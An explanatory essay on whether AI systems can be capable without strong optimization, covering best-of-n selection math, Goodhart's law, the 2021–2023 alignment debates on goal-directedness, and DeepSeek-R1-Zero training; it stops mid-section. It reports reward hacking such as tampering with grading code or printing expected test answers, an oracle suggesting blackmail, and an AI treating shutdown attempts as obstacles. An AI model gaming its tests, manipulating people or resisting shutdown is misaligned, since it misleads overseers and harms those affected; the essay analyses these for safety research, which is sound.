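# Can an AI system be capable without strong optimization?

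## What do "optimizing harder" and "capable" mean?

Optimization is any process that picks, out of many possibilities, one that scores high on some objective. AI developers use it to train neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts these parameters to raise the network's score. After training, developers can use more computation to generate several answers and keep the best. A system that can act, by running commands or sending messages, can also push events towards a particular result.

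Strong optimization worries many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the field, illustrates the worry with an AI asked to paint a car pink. A sensible system would paint the car and stop, but one that optimizes without limit might fill galaxies with pink cars, because each additional car very slightly raises the probability that at least one is pink.

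Critics of making an AI system optimize less argue that strong optimization is what makes the system useful, so a developer who weakens it also weakens the product. Their opponents think a developer can keep the capability while capping the optimization, aiming it at something else, or replacing it with learned knowledge. Both camps use "optimization" for at least three different things, and a claim that is true of one may not be true of another.

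### Training, selection and steering

A coding assistant can show all three. Developers now train such assistants largely on what *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) calls verifiable rewards. The model gets a snapshot of a software project and a description of a problem to fix, and it earns the reward if its fix passes hidden automated tests. Reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then adjusts the model's parameters. Suppose a company trains a model heavily in this way and sells it as an autocomplete tool. The tool writes one suggestion without comparing it to any other, and nothing happens until a programmer accepts it. The training was intense, but the finished product does no searching and has almost no influence of its own on events.

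A crude program could try to fix a broken function by making random edits, running the tests after each edit and keeping the version that passes the most. The program has had no training, so any success it has comes from run-time search, the computation a system uses to produce and compare candidates while it is in use. When the program finishes, it outputs a patch and stops.

A maintenance script can steer a small part of the world without being trained or comparing options. Suppose an engineer writes a few lines of code that monitor a website and undo the latest change whenever the error rate climbs. The site will keep returning to the same healthy state after many kinds of disturbances.

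Abram Demski makes a closely related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can build any candidate, score it, throw it away and try again, and only the final output matters. A controller, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, can't go back and retry, and each action changes what it can do next. Training and run-time search are both selection, and steering is control. One often contains the other. For example, a chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well from the first move to the last, but it chooses every move by searching through alternatives. Demski thinks the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. If he is right, it may be easy to build a maintenance script that steers without searching, but much harder to build a system that runs a company that way.

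A trained model can also be an optimizer itself, separate from the procedure that trained it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case, and counts a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it holds water in without searching, and neither does the maintenance script. Demski objects that the definition also excludes much stronger controllers that work without explicit search. This matters in practice because a developer could truthfully report that a system contains no search while the system keeps pushing the world hard in one direction.

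Developers can sometimes replace one kind of optimization with another, so a rule that limits only one kind can leave the other open to them. OpenAI built WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, and improved it both by reinforcement learning and by generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the version that picked from 64 answers did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps because it visited many more websites.

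### What the score measures

Each of these cases needs a score, and the score is rarely what people actually want. A user of a coding assistant wants software that works, which is the intended goal. Checking this directly takes expert time, so developers substitute a proxy objective, a score they can compute easily, such as the share of tests passed or the rating from a second model trained on human judgements.

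Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes the danger in this substitution. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Test results are good evidence of whether code works when its author never saw the tests, but much weaker evidence when a process selected the code for passing them, because the selection favours anything that raises the pass rate, including tricks that have nothing to do with working software. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far such selection can go before the intended goal suffers.

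Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the proxy in a way that fails the intended goal. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) defines it as appearing to succeed without completing the underlying task, and measures it by planting loopholes in 89 coding environments so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Strong systems do this too. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that on hard problems, frontier coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

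### Counting the bits

Comparing how hard two systems optimize requires a unit, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure starts with the fraction of all possible results that are at least as good as the one a process achieved, judged by the process's own preferences. The base-two logarithm of one over that fraction is the process's optimization power in bits, so each additional bit means the fraction is half as large. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a result only one random try in a million would match comes to 19.9 bits.

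The same essay then asks what "a million random tries" means. The question matters because every such measure needs a baseline for what would have happened without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several proposals, calls this baseline a default distribution, which can represent what we expect if the agent does nothing. For a language model, the natural choice is the base distribution, the spread of outputs the model would produce before anyone selects among them by score.

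The choice of baseline greatly changes the answer. Producing one specific correct patch of 100 characters, written in an alphabet of 64 symbols, takes 600 bits of optimization relative to random typing, but only 3 bits relative to a trained model that produces it once in every eight attempts. Training supplied the other 597 bits, so someone who measures only what happens at run time will report that the system barely optimizes. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which has to search afresh in every game.

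Steering is even harder to measure. A selection process has a set of candidates, so an observer can compare the winner with a random pick. A controller takes only one path, so, as Demski notes, an observer has to invent the other paths it might have taken, and may also have to guess its objective.

Best-of-n is the clearest case, and much of the experimental work uses it. The system draws n outputs from its base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When n is 1,024, that output ranks on average at about the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution. Measured by rank, this is 10 bits of selection, since 2^10 = 1,024.

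Researchers more often quote the KL divergence. It compares two whole distributions, here the outputs after selection and the outputs before. For each output that the selected system might produce, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the output has become, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, worth about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

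and for 1,024 draws this gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits.

The divergence is 1.44 bits short of 10 because best-of-n doesn't always pick from the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution. A system that picked evenly from exactly that top slice (a quantilizer) would have a divergence of ln 1,024 nats, which is the full 10 bits. With best-of-n, about 37% of the time none of the 1,024 draws lands in the top 1/1,024, and the winner comes from somewhat lower down. If u is the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given output, selection makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n. So the 10 bits measure how rare a typical winner is, and the 8.56 bits measure how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved.

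Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the model almost never repeats an output and no two outputs have the same score. The paper's counterexample is a coin flip in which heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. However many times the model flips, the most it can do is return heads nearly always, which moves it at most ln 2, or one bit, from its starting distribution.

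Coding tests often have this kind of two-way outcome. If half of a model's patches pass a suite that returns only pass or fail, then using the suite to choose among 1,024 patches adds at most one bit of selection by either measure, however much computing power it uses. A regulator who counted samples or electricity would badly overstate the optimization pressure on the output.

The table gives the ceiling and the highest possible win rate for several values of n. The win rate is how often the selected output beats a single ordinary draw on the proxy score, and Beirami and colleagues give its maximum as n/(n + 1).

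| Samples drawn | Selection by rank | Ceiling on KL divergence | Ceiling on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) | 80% |
| 64 | 6 bits | 3.17 nats (4.58 bits) | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 5.93 nats (8.56 bits) | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 10.0 nats (14.4 bits) | over 99.99% |

The compute needed for sampling grows quickly, so OpenAI uses reinforcement learning when it wants to optimize harder. It also warns that the same divergence in nats does not mean the same improvement under both methods, because best-of-n improves more per nat when the divergence is small.

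Engineers usually try to keep a model's divergence from its base distribution small to protect its abilities. Beirami and colleagues explain that a system that stays near its base distribution largely keeps the skills it had there. People working in this area treat distance from the base as a drawback they accept in exchange for a higher score, which fits poorly with the idea that optimization pressure and capability are the same thing.

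### Capability and usefulness

Drawing on the philosophy of human abilities, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a language model is an agent. Usefulness, by contrast, is how well the system's actual output serves the intended goal. A coding model that could write a working program, but instead writes one that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers, has the capability but is of no use.

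Harding and Sharadin's account also requires deciding what counts as part of the model. They identify a language model with its core function, which turns a string of text fragments into scores for the next one. They treat the procedure that samples from those scores as a background condition. On that view, drawing 1,024 patches and keeping the best changes the circumstances in which someone uses the model, but not the model's capability. A company that sells the whole package would reasonably count the sampling as part of the product. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether extra search had made "the system" more capable.

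The gap between a proxy and the intended goal can be large. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see one set of tests, which checks features one at a time, but not a second set, which combines those features as a real user would. Every frontier agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

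*SpecBench* treats that gap as a measure of reward hacking, which probably overestimates the agents' skill. An agent may fail the hidden tests because it aimed only at the visible ones, or because it cannot build an operating system. Smaller models had larger gaps, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The result shows that proxy scores overstate usefulness on long jobs, but it doesn't show how much capability the agents left unused.

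*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes nearer to separating the two. It gave 13 frontier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading code. Simple changes to the environment closed off the shortcuts and cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. These changes made the systems safer without reducing the optimization.

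### A claim that is true by definition

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into what may be the best-known definition of machine intelligence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In the mathematical version, an agent receives a reward signal from each environment, and its intelligence is its expected reward, summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that preference for simplicity but welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decision making.

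The claim that capability requires strong optimization is true by definition if "capable" means good at achieving goals and "optimizing strongly" means reliably bringing about results that rank high on a goal. Yudkowsky's formula, that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", makes the claim circular in the same way. No experiment can refute such a claim, and it doesn't help a developer decide whether to cap a search.

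Even then, the definition covers only steering. Legg and Hutter leave open how an agent arrives at its actions. The agent can be any function, or a human pushing buttons. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best possible player always guesses one, which requires no search or learning. If the coins might be biased, a good player has to keep count and adapt. The wider the range of games, the less likely a fixed rule is to work. The definition cannot settle the factual question of whether playing a wide range of games well requires search at run time or only a lot of training beforehand.

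Legg and Hutter also concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no goal to apply its intelligence to. They set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. For tools, they dismiss the case too quickly, because a coding model with no project of its own can still have abilities that show up whenever a user supplies the goal.

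An informative version of the claim therefore needs separate measurements. Pressure has to come from the process, for example the number of samples or the KL divergence from a stated base. Capability has to come from tasks on which researchers have made a real effort to draw out the best performance. Usefulness has to come from checks that played no part in the selection, as the hidden tests in *SpecBench* do. With those in hand, the dispute splits into three claims that can each turn out false:

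1. Capability is impossible without strong optimization.
2. Capability and optimization rise together in practice.
3. At the current margin, less optimization pressure means less usefulness.

A single clear counterexample would refute claim 1, but its defenders would first have to specify the kind of optimization they mean. If training counts, almost every modern AI system satisfies the claim trivially, and the claim gives no reason to oppose limits on search or steering. Claim 2 describes a tendency, so it can survive exceptions. Testing it requires comparing many systems and checking whether something else, such as a larger budget, increases both optimization and capability.

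Claim 3 matters most to a company with a product to ship. To test it, a developer would turn the optimization pressure down slightly from its current level, hold everything else fixed, and score the output against the intended goal. Claim 3 is also the most independent of the three. It could be false even if claim 1 is true, because developers may already optimize their proxies past the point where more pressure helps. It could also be true even if claim 1 is false, because there may be an unoptimized route to the same ability that nobody has found.

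## Why might hard tasks require strong optimization?

The best-known argument that hard tasks require strong optimization is about the jobs people would like powerful AI systems to do, such as curing a disease or inventing a new technology. Its defenders think that only a system that pushes hard towards a result can do such jobs, however its developers built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. He defended this view in 2021 in a long written debate with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic alignment researcher. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to pin the idea down in a short dialogue, which drew replies from Ngo and from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Soares gave his own version in 2023, and Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances,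 misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, worked out a longer one. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A hard task has very few working plans among a vast number of possible ones.
2. Finding a working plan therefore takes a lot of selection.
3. The real world keeps upsetting plans, so the selection has to go on while the work is under way.
4. Whatever succeeds will therefore steer events strongly towards one result, past whatever obstacles come up.

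If all four hold, then capability on hard tasks is impossible without strong optimization, and the optimization in question is steering.

### Which tasks are hard?

For Barnett and Gillen, a hard task has a huge space of possible action sequences, very few of which succeed. People can describe the task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps. The obstacles are also new and unlike one another. Baking a cake from exact instructions is not hard in this sense, but the Manhattan Project was. It took three years, and its scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities too complicated to calculate directly.

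This definition makes premise 1 true automatically, so the dispute becomes which tasks qualify. Raemon's example was a plan to cure cancer. In his reply, Ngo substituted other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without endangering anyone. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be grouped with that task rather than with chess.

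One reader suggested that the danger depends on how tricky a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is tricky but isolated, whereas starting a large company is both tricky and entangled. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of trickiness rather than at half or ten times as much. The reader admitted that nobody knows the threshold. Even the company example depends on exactly what the task requires, because a program that only trades shares might make a billion dollars, but it couldn't build a product and win customers from established rivals.

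Soares made a larger concession in the same discussion, that an enormous amount of fast trial and error could plausibly cure cancer without a system that reasons its way through surprises. If so, curing cancer, the usual example in this argument, may not be hard in the required sense. The missing threshold is a serious gap, because a developer can't use the argument to tell whether next year's product needs strong steering.

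### Who supplies the selection?

Suppose a project involves 50 decisions, each with ten options, and only one option at each decision lets the project succeed. Random choices would succeed once in 10^50 attempts, so a successful plan takes about 166 bits of selection relative to chance. If a trained system knows the field well enough to choose correctly nine times out of ten, it will get all 50 decisions right about once in 194 attempts, and run-time search has to supply fewer than 8 bits. If it chooses correctly 99 times out of 100, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts without comparing any plans.

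Premise 2 is true in that the bits have to come from somewhere. But most of them can come from training, as with the 100-character patch, so the finished system may have little left to search for.

Raemon's dialogue starts from the same premise but concludes that the danger lies in the search for a plan, regardless of who carries it out. It describes an oracle, a system that only answers questions, and a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that work would involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them would harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. The oracle has no ambitions of its own, but a user who carried out its top-ranked plan could still cause a disaster.

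Raemon doubts that it would be enough for a careful user to read the plans and throw out the bad ones. The user may fail to recognize a harmful plan, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

A trained model doesn't draw evenly from all possible plans, which weakens the argument that most working plans are harmful. It draws from its base distribution, so a model trained on human writing will mostly propose things that people might propose, such as drug trials and screening programmes. The claim may still be true of all possible plans, and it starts to matter when someone selects for working plans so strongly that the selection outweighs the base distribution. In that case, the warning applies to an oracle as much as to a system that acts.

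Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks having humans carry out an AI's plans adds some safety. People will usually stop if they can see that a plan leads to disaster, so a catastrophic plan has to be complicated enough to fool them. An oracle would therefore become dangerous only at a higher level of intelligence than a system that acts for itself. Yudkowsky considers this a small improvement at best. His example of a plan powerful enough to change the world's prospects is a set of instructions for building microscopic machines, trillions of atoms at a time, which no human could check. He thinks a plan simple enough to check would be practically useless.

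### Deep and shallow problem-solving

One of the main disagreements in the 2021 debate was whether training can supply the selection required for hard tasks. Yudkowsky distinguished between shallow and deep patterns. A system memorizes shallow patterns in great numbers, and they work on problems like those it has seen. Deep patterns are general methods for finding actions that lead to a result. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, mostly as a huge collection of shallow patterns.

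Yudkowsky accepted that shallow patterns might go a long way in mathematics. A system with a vast memory and a deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He thought science was different, because a scientist has to invent hypotheses about the real world and then design experiments to distinguish between them. Designing an experiment already means searching for actions based on their consequences. He argued that a system that can plan experiments is close to being able to plan other things, just as nobody could train a system to drive red cars well without giving it most of what it needs to drive blue ones.

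Ngo agreed that such shared patterns exist but thought Yudkowsky overestimated how closely they link different abilities. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete with one another, with almost no selection for doing science. AI developers can train for a different mix of abilities, so an AI system might do science as well as Einstein but be much worse at seizing power. Ngo imagined one that runs excellent experiments for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory.

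Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would hold. He recalled that developers had trained a language model on passages of a few hundred tokens and then found it could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase either. But going from a few days to a multi-year research programme is an increase of several hundred times, and neither of them had evidence about an increase that large.

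The enormous improvement in language models since GPT-3 doesn't settle the matter in Ngo's favour, because developers have also added heavy reinforcement learning and run-time search. These are the kinds of training and computation Yudkowsky would expect to produce deep patterns. A fair test would have to separate the contribution of each ingredient.

### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

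Soares defended premise 3 in his comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He imagined a biologist who tries to write a complete research plan before starting, and so has to decide what to do after every possible result of the first experiment and of each follow-up. With only 20 experiments and four possible results each, the plan has about a trillion branches. A biologist who waits for each result has to think about only 20 results. Many of the trillion branches would also contain surprises that require rethinking the whole field, and the planner would have to do this even for discoveries that will never happen.

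A system that reasons as it goes is therefore a compressed form of the plan. Soares concluded that an oracle, asked for a plan of this kind, can produce only four things:

- a report that it found no plan;
- a report that it ran out of time or memory;
- a plan that involves running some other reasoning system;
- a request for a constant flow of observations, in return for which it recommends one action at a time.

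An oracle that gives either of the two reports is useless. In the other two cases, something is reasoning in real time, and developers have to make it safe, whatever they call it.

Barnett and Gillen also argue that training on varied enough tasks should favour systems that compute strategies when they need them. Working out a response to every possible obstacle during training would take a huge amount of computation, most of it for obstacles that never arise. Storing the desired outcome and working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less. Stored responses also fail when a new kind of obstacle appears, while a system that represents the desired outcome can at least search for another way to reach it.

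Premise 3 is the best supported of the four, though good advance knowledge can reduce how much re-planning a task needs. Readers of Raemon's post argued about whether a beginner could beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his generation, with the help of a book written by God. Some thought a perfect book might contain simple principles that no human has found. Others expected the beginner to keep blundering while Carlsen calculated further ahead. They didn't settle the question, and nobody knows how many such principles remain to be found in medicine or engineering either.

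The premise also doesn't specify who re-plans. Engineers could give an AI system a specification, build the prototype it designs, discover what the specification had left out and ask again. The engineers would then be doing the re-planning, while the system answered one question at a time. Yudkowsky would probably object that producing a new design already requires the system to try ideas, see why they fail and change course, if only in simulation.

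Barnett and Gillen object that keeping people in this role slows the research. Once the AI system works on problems that its overseers don't understand, they limit its pace, and the research goes little faster than human research. The system could tell them what it needs to learn next, but if they simply defer to it, they are no longer directing anything. This is a good argument that weaker steering makes a system less useful, but it doesn't show that weaker steering makes the work impossible, since humans already do research at human speed.

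### A chess program and the room around it

In his 2023 version, Soares made premise 4 more precise by defining "wanting" in terms of behaviour. An AI system wants an outcome, in this sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system or whether it feels anything.

By this standard a chess program wants checkmate. It plans many moves ahead, and whatever defence its opponent tries, it finds another way to win. One critic pointed out that this persistence doesn't extend beyond the game. If the opponent tips over the board, swaps two pieces or refuses to move the program's pieces for it, the program does nothing. It has no representation of the physical board or the person playing, so it can't treat either as an obstacle.

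Soares could correctly reply that the program still steers strongly within chess. But then premise 4 establishes only that a system that succeeds at a task has to steer the things the task depends on, which is much less than it seemed to establish. The system may not steer anything else at all.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also commented on Raemon's post, explained that chess programs consider only legal moves because programmers can describe every legal move and confine the search to them. A person who only wanted to win would buy a copy of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Mowshowitz expects a powerful general AI system to look for solutions outside the game in the same way.

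Another reader imagined such a system as an oracle that knows about the world and searches for the surest way to beat a grandmaster. It might advise its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realize that his opponent knows about his affair, and would lose on purpose.

Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems, meaning those that pursue goals across many situations and by many means, will complete tasks better, but he denied that a system must be highly agentic to complete a task very well. Chess programs support his view, since they beat grandmasters without using means outside the game, such as blackmail. If a much less agentic system is good enough, then selecting for success at the task needn't produce a highly agentic one. Ngo therefore thought the important question was how agentic the first system able to do a given job would be. Whether developers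 would settle for that system when a more agentic one could do better depends on competition between them.

How well the chess example applies to science depends on how developers divide the work. A program that looks for a molecule that binds to a certain protein searches a space almost as self-contained as chess. A system that runs an entire research institute has to deal with suppliers, regulators, rival laboratories and its own staff, so anything that threatens the project becomes an obstacle for the system to remove. Premise 4 therefore has force for the system running the institute, but very little for the molecule search.

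Developers could also put limits on the institute-running system. Barnett and Gillen distinguish outcome goals from constraints on behaviour. With a pure outcome goal, someone who knows the final state of the world learns nothing more about success from knowing how the system got there. In symbols, with G for success, S for the final state and A for the actions,

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S).

By contrast, whether a system obeys a constraint such as "always act kindly" depends only on its actions and their immediate effects, not on the distant future. Many tasks combine a distant goal with constraints. For example, a chess program tries to reach checkmate but may make only legal moves.

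Barnett and Gillen accept that a system capable of novel science could have constraints as well as goals, rather than pursuing outcomes by any means necessary. But they worry that simple constraints fail under strong optimization. For example, a system that may not state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A better constraint would forbid leaving people with false beliefs, but that is a rule about outcomes, so the system would have to reason about outcomes to obey it. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns how hard it is to write good constraints. Chess programs do an enormous amount of search without making illegal moves, because programmers could state the legal-move rule exactly and enforce it outside the part of the program that searches.

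### Two senses of "want"

In 2023, language models were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares argued that year that these were almost the same fact. He reasoned that a system that drifted towards a new target at each obstacle would never reach its original one, so systems that learned to finish long projects would also come to look as if they wanted things.

He separately claimed that the system might not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want food, company and admiration, and once they invented contraception, pursuing these wants no longer reliably led to descendants. An AI system might likewise learn to pursue something that only correlated with success in training. It would then treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

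Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. It would use the same skills to answer just as well if asked about Y. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles in 2023, and a program could carry out those suggestions. By Soares's definition, the combination wants things, but the user chooses what it wants by writing a prompt and can change what it wants by writing a different one.

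Arguments for AI catastrophe depend on a strong sense of "wanting", in which a system has a goal that developers can't choose or easily detect, and that leads it to undermine their tests. Christiano accused Soares of using the same word for both this and a weaker sense. Long tasks require wanting in the weaker sense, but it doesn't follow that they require the strong, dangerous kind.

Christiano is right that Premise 4 supports only the weak sense. Anything stronger rests on Soares's separate claim about what training instils, for which Soares admitted he was offering even less argument. Christiano does share some of the concern, because he thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is likely to end up wanting reward, or something closely tied to it. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence and sees no special link to long tasks. Each new model therefore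 provides evidence, and people who expected long tasks to bring goals should change their minds if models handle longer tasks and the goals don't appear.

Soares's defenders answered that wanting comes in degrees, and that an AI still wants something even if its users can see and control what it wants. They preferred to establish that long tasks and wanting go together before arguing about whether developers will keep control. This position is coherent, but it gives up much of what made the original argument alarming. Meanwhile, the tasks have grown much longer, and coding agents in *SpecBench* now attempt to write an operating-system kernel. Researchers have also begun to measure how persistently models pursue goals.

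### A harmless model inside a loop

If re-planning is the difficulty, a developer can ask the model for the next step every time something changes. The model doesn't have to optimize for where the steps lead. One of Christiano's allies compared this to a company that pursues a long-term aim even though its employee thinks only about today's assignment, because a manager chooses each day's assignment with that aim in mind.

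The reply is that people will have to live with the whole system, which includes the model, the program that keeps querying it, and the tools that carry out its answers. The model by itself only answers questions, but the whole system may get past one obstacle after another on its way to a fixed result. Harder problems also give developers a reason to let the system handle more obstacles by itself. They could end up with a system that steers very strongly without ever having trained a network with goals about the outside world. The person who gave this reply was presenting the other side's case, and thought developers would have plenty of attractive ways to leave that path.

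Christiano's side can accept that the system as a whole steers toward a goal. In the systems of 2023, people had written the loop, understood why it worked, could read the intermediate goals in the model's text and could direct the loop at a different goal. His ally conceded that such systems would be less reassuring if most of their skill came from reinforcement learning rather than from parts that people had designed. That concession matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train coding agents.

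A similar reply applies to oracles, systems that only answer questions. Suppose an oracle could design a working fusion power plant in a single answer. It would never see the construction site, so it would have to anticipate every important problem and build the remedies into the design. It might do this by running something like a simulation of the project, searching for ways around obstacles as an agent would in the world. It might even need more foresight than an agent, since it couldn't correct mistakes later. On this view, limiting a system to answering questions changes how it interacts with the world, but we can infer little from that limit about how it reasons.

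This is a strong reason to expect selection inside a capable oracle, but a weaker reason to expect steering. An oracle can search through thousands of designs and then stop, as a chess program does after choosing a move. Defenders of oracles also argue that a model can't change its training data while it learns to predict them, so training does little to encourage a habit of influencing the world. A design that nobody can fully check is still risky, for the reasons in Raemon's dialogue.

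### Which premise does each side reject?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four premises. Barnett and Gillen do too, but leave room for constraints. Ngo accepts that some tasks are hard in the required sense, but doubts that the useful tasks are. He mainly disputes premise 4, because he expects the first systems that do valuable scientific work to be much less agentic than humans. Christiano rejects premise 4 only if "steers" means that the model has a goal of its own. People who want engineers to do the reorienting accept that plans must change, but deny that the AI system has to change them.

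Shah accepts the whole argument for plans that would transform the world, but is more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks there is a fair chance that the steering will be aimed at something good enough to avoid catastrophe. He also expects shallow patterns to deepen gradually, whereas he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharp change from a collection of shallow patterns to a real planner. A gradual change would let developers study moderately strong steering before they had to deal with extreme steering.

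One critic of Soares tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system no more agentic than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it. He proposed testing the first prediction with a blind comparison by human or AI judges, but he had no test for the second. Another participant replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define "tool-like", and that finding a definition might take new science.

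## How much skill does reinforcement learning on results add?

Researchers can isolate one of these ingredients in language models by comparing the same model before and after its developers train it to get results.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the token the writer used, whether or not the text was true or solved a problem. This produces a base model. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This objective is outcome-based, which means the score depends on the result and not on how the model reached it.

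Pretraining optimizes a model for prediction, and reinforcement learning then optimizes it for success at tasks. A developer who worries about systems that push for results would cut back on reinforcement learning. The more of a model's skill comes from that training, the more capability it would lose.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran an unusually clean version of the experiment in January 2025. Developers often train a base model to imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company skipped this step for R1-Zero and trained its base model directly on results. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning between designated tags. No reward depended on how it reasoned. The company did not use a neural network as the judge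 because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

It then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. Learning therefore has to start from successes the model already produces occasionally, on that problem or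 on related ones.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per question. Taking the most common of several sampled answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

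DeepSeek penalized the model for diverging from a reference model, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference with the model's latest version. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model could move away from its base distribution, but not how far.

A fivefold improvement is strong evidence that optimizing for results makes a model more useful. But 15.6% is an average over single attempts, so we can't tell from it whether the base model couldn't solve most of the problems at all or could solve them only occasionally.

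### What happens with 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to tell these two possibilities apart. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include at least one of them:

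pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easier problems, which a base model solves 30% of the time, and 50 harder ones, which it solves 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, its pass@256 is 99.7%. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the easier problems to 90% but lowers it on the harder ones to 0.1%. Pass@1 almost triples, to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 61%. The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it is much less likely to solve the harder problems, even with many attempts.

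Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

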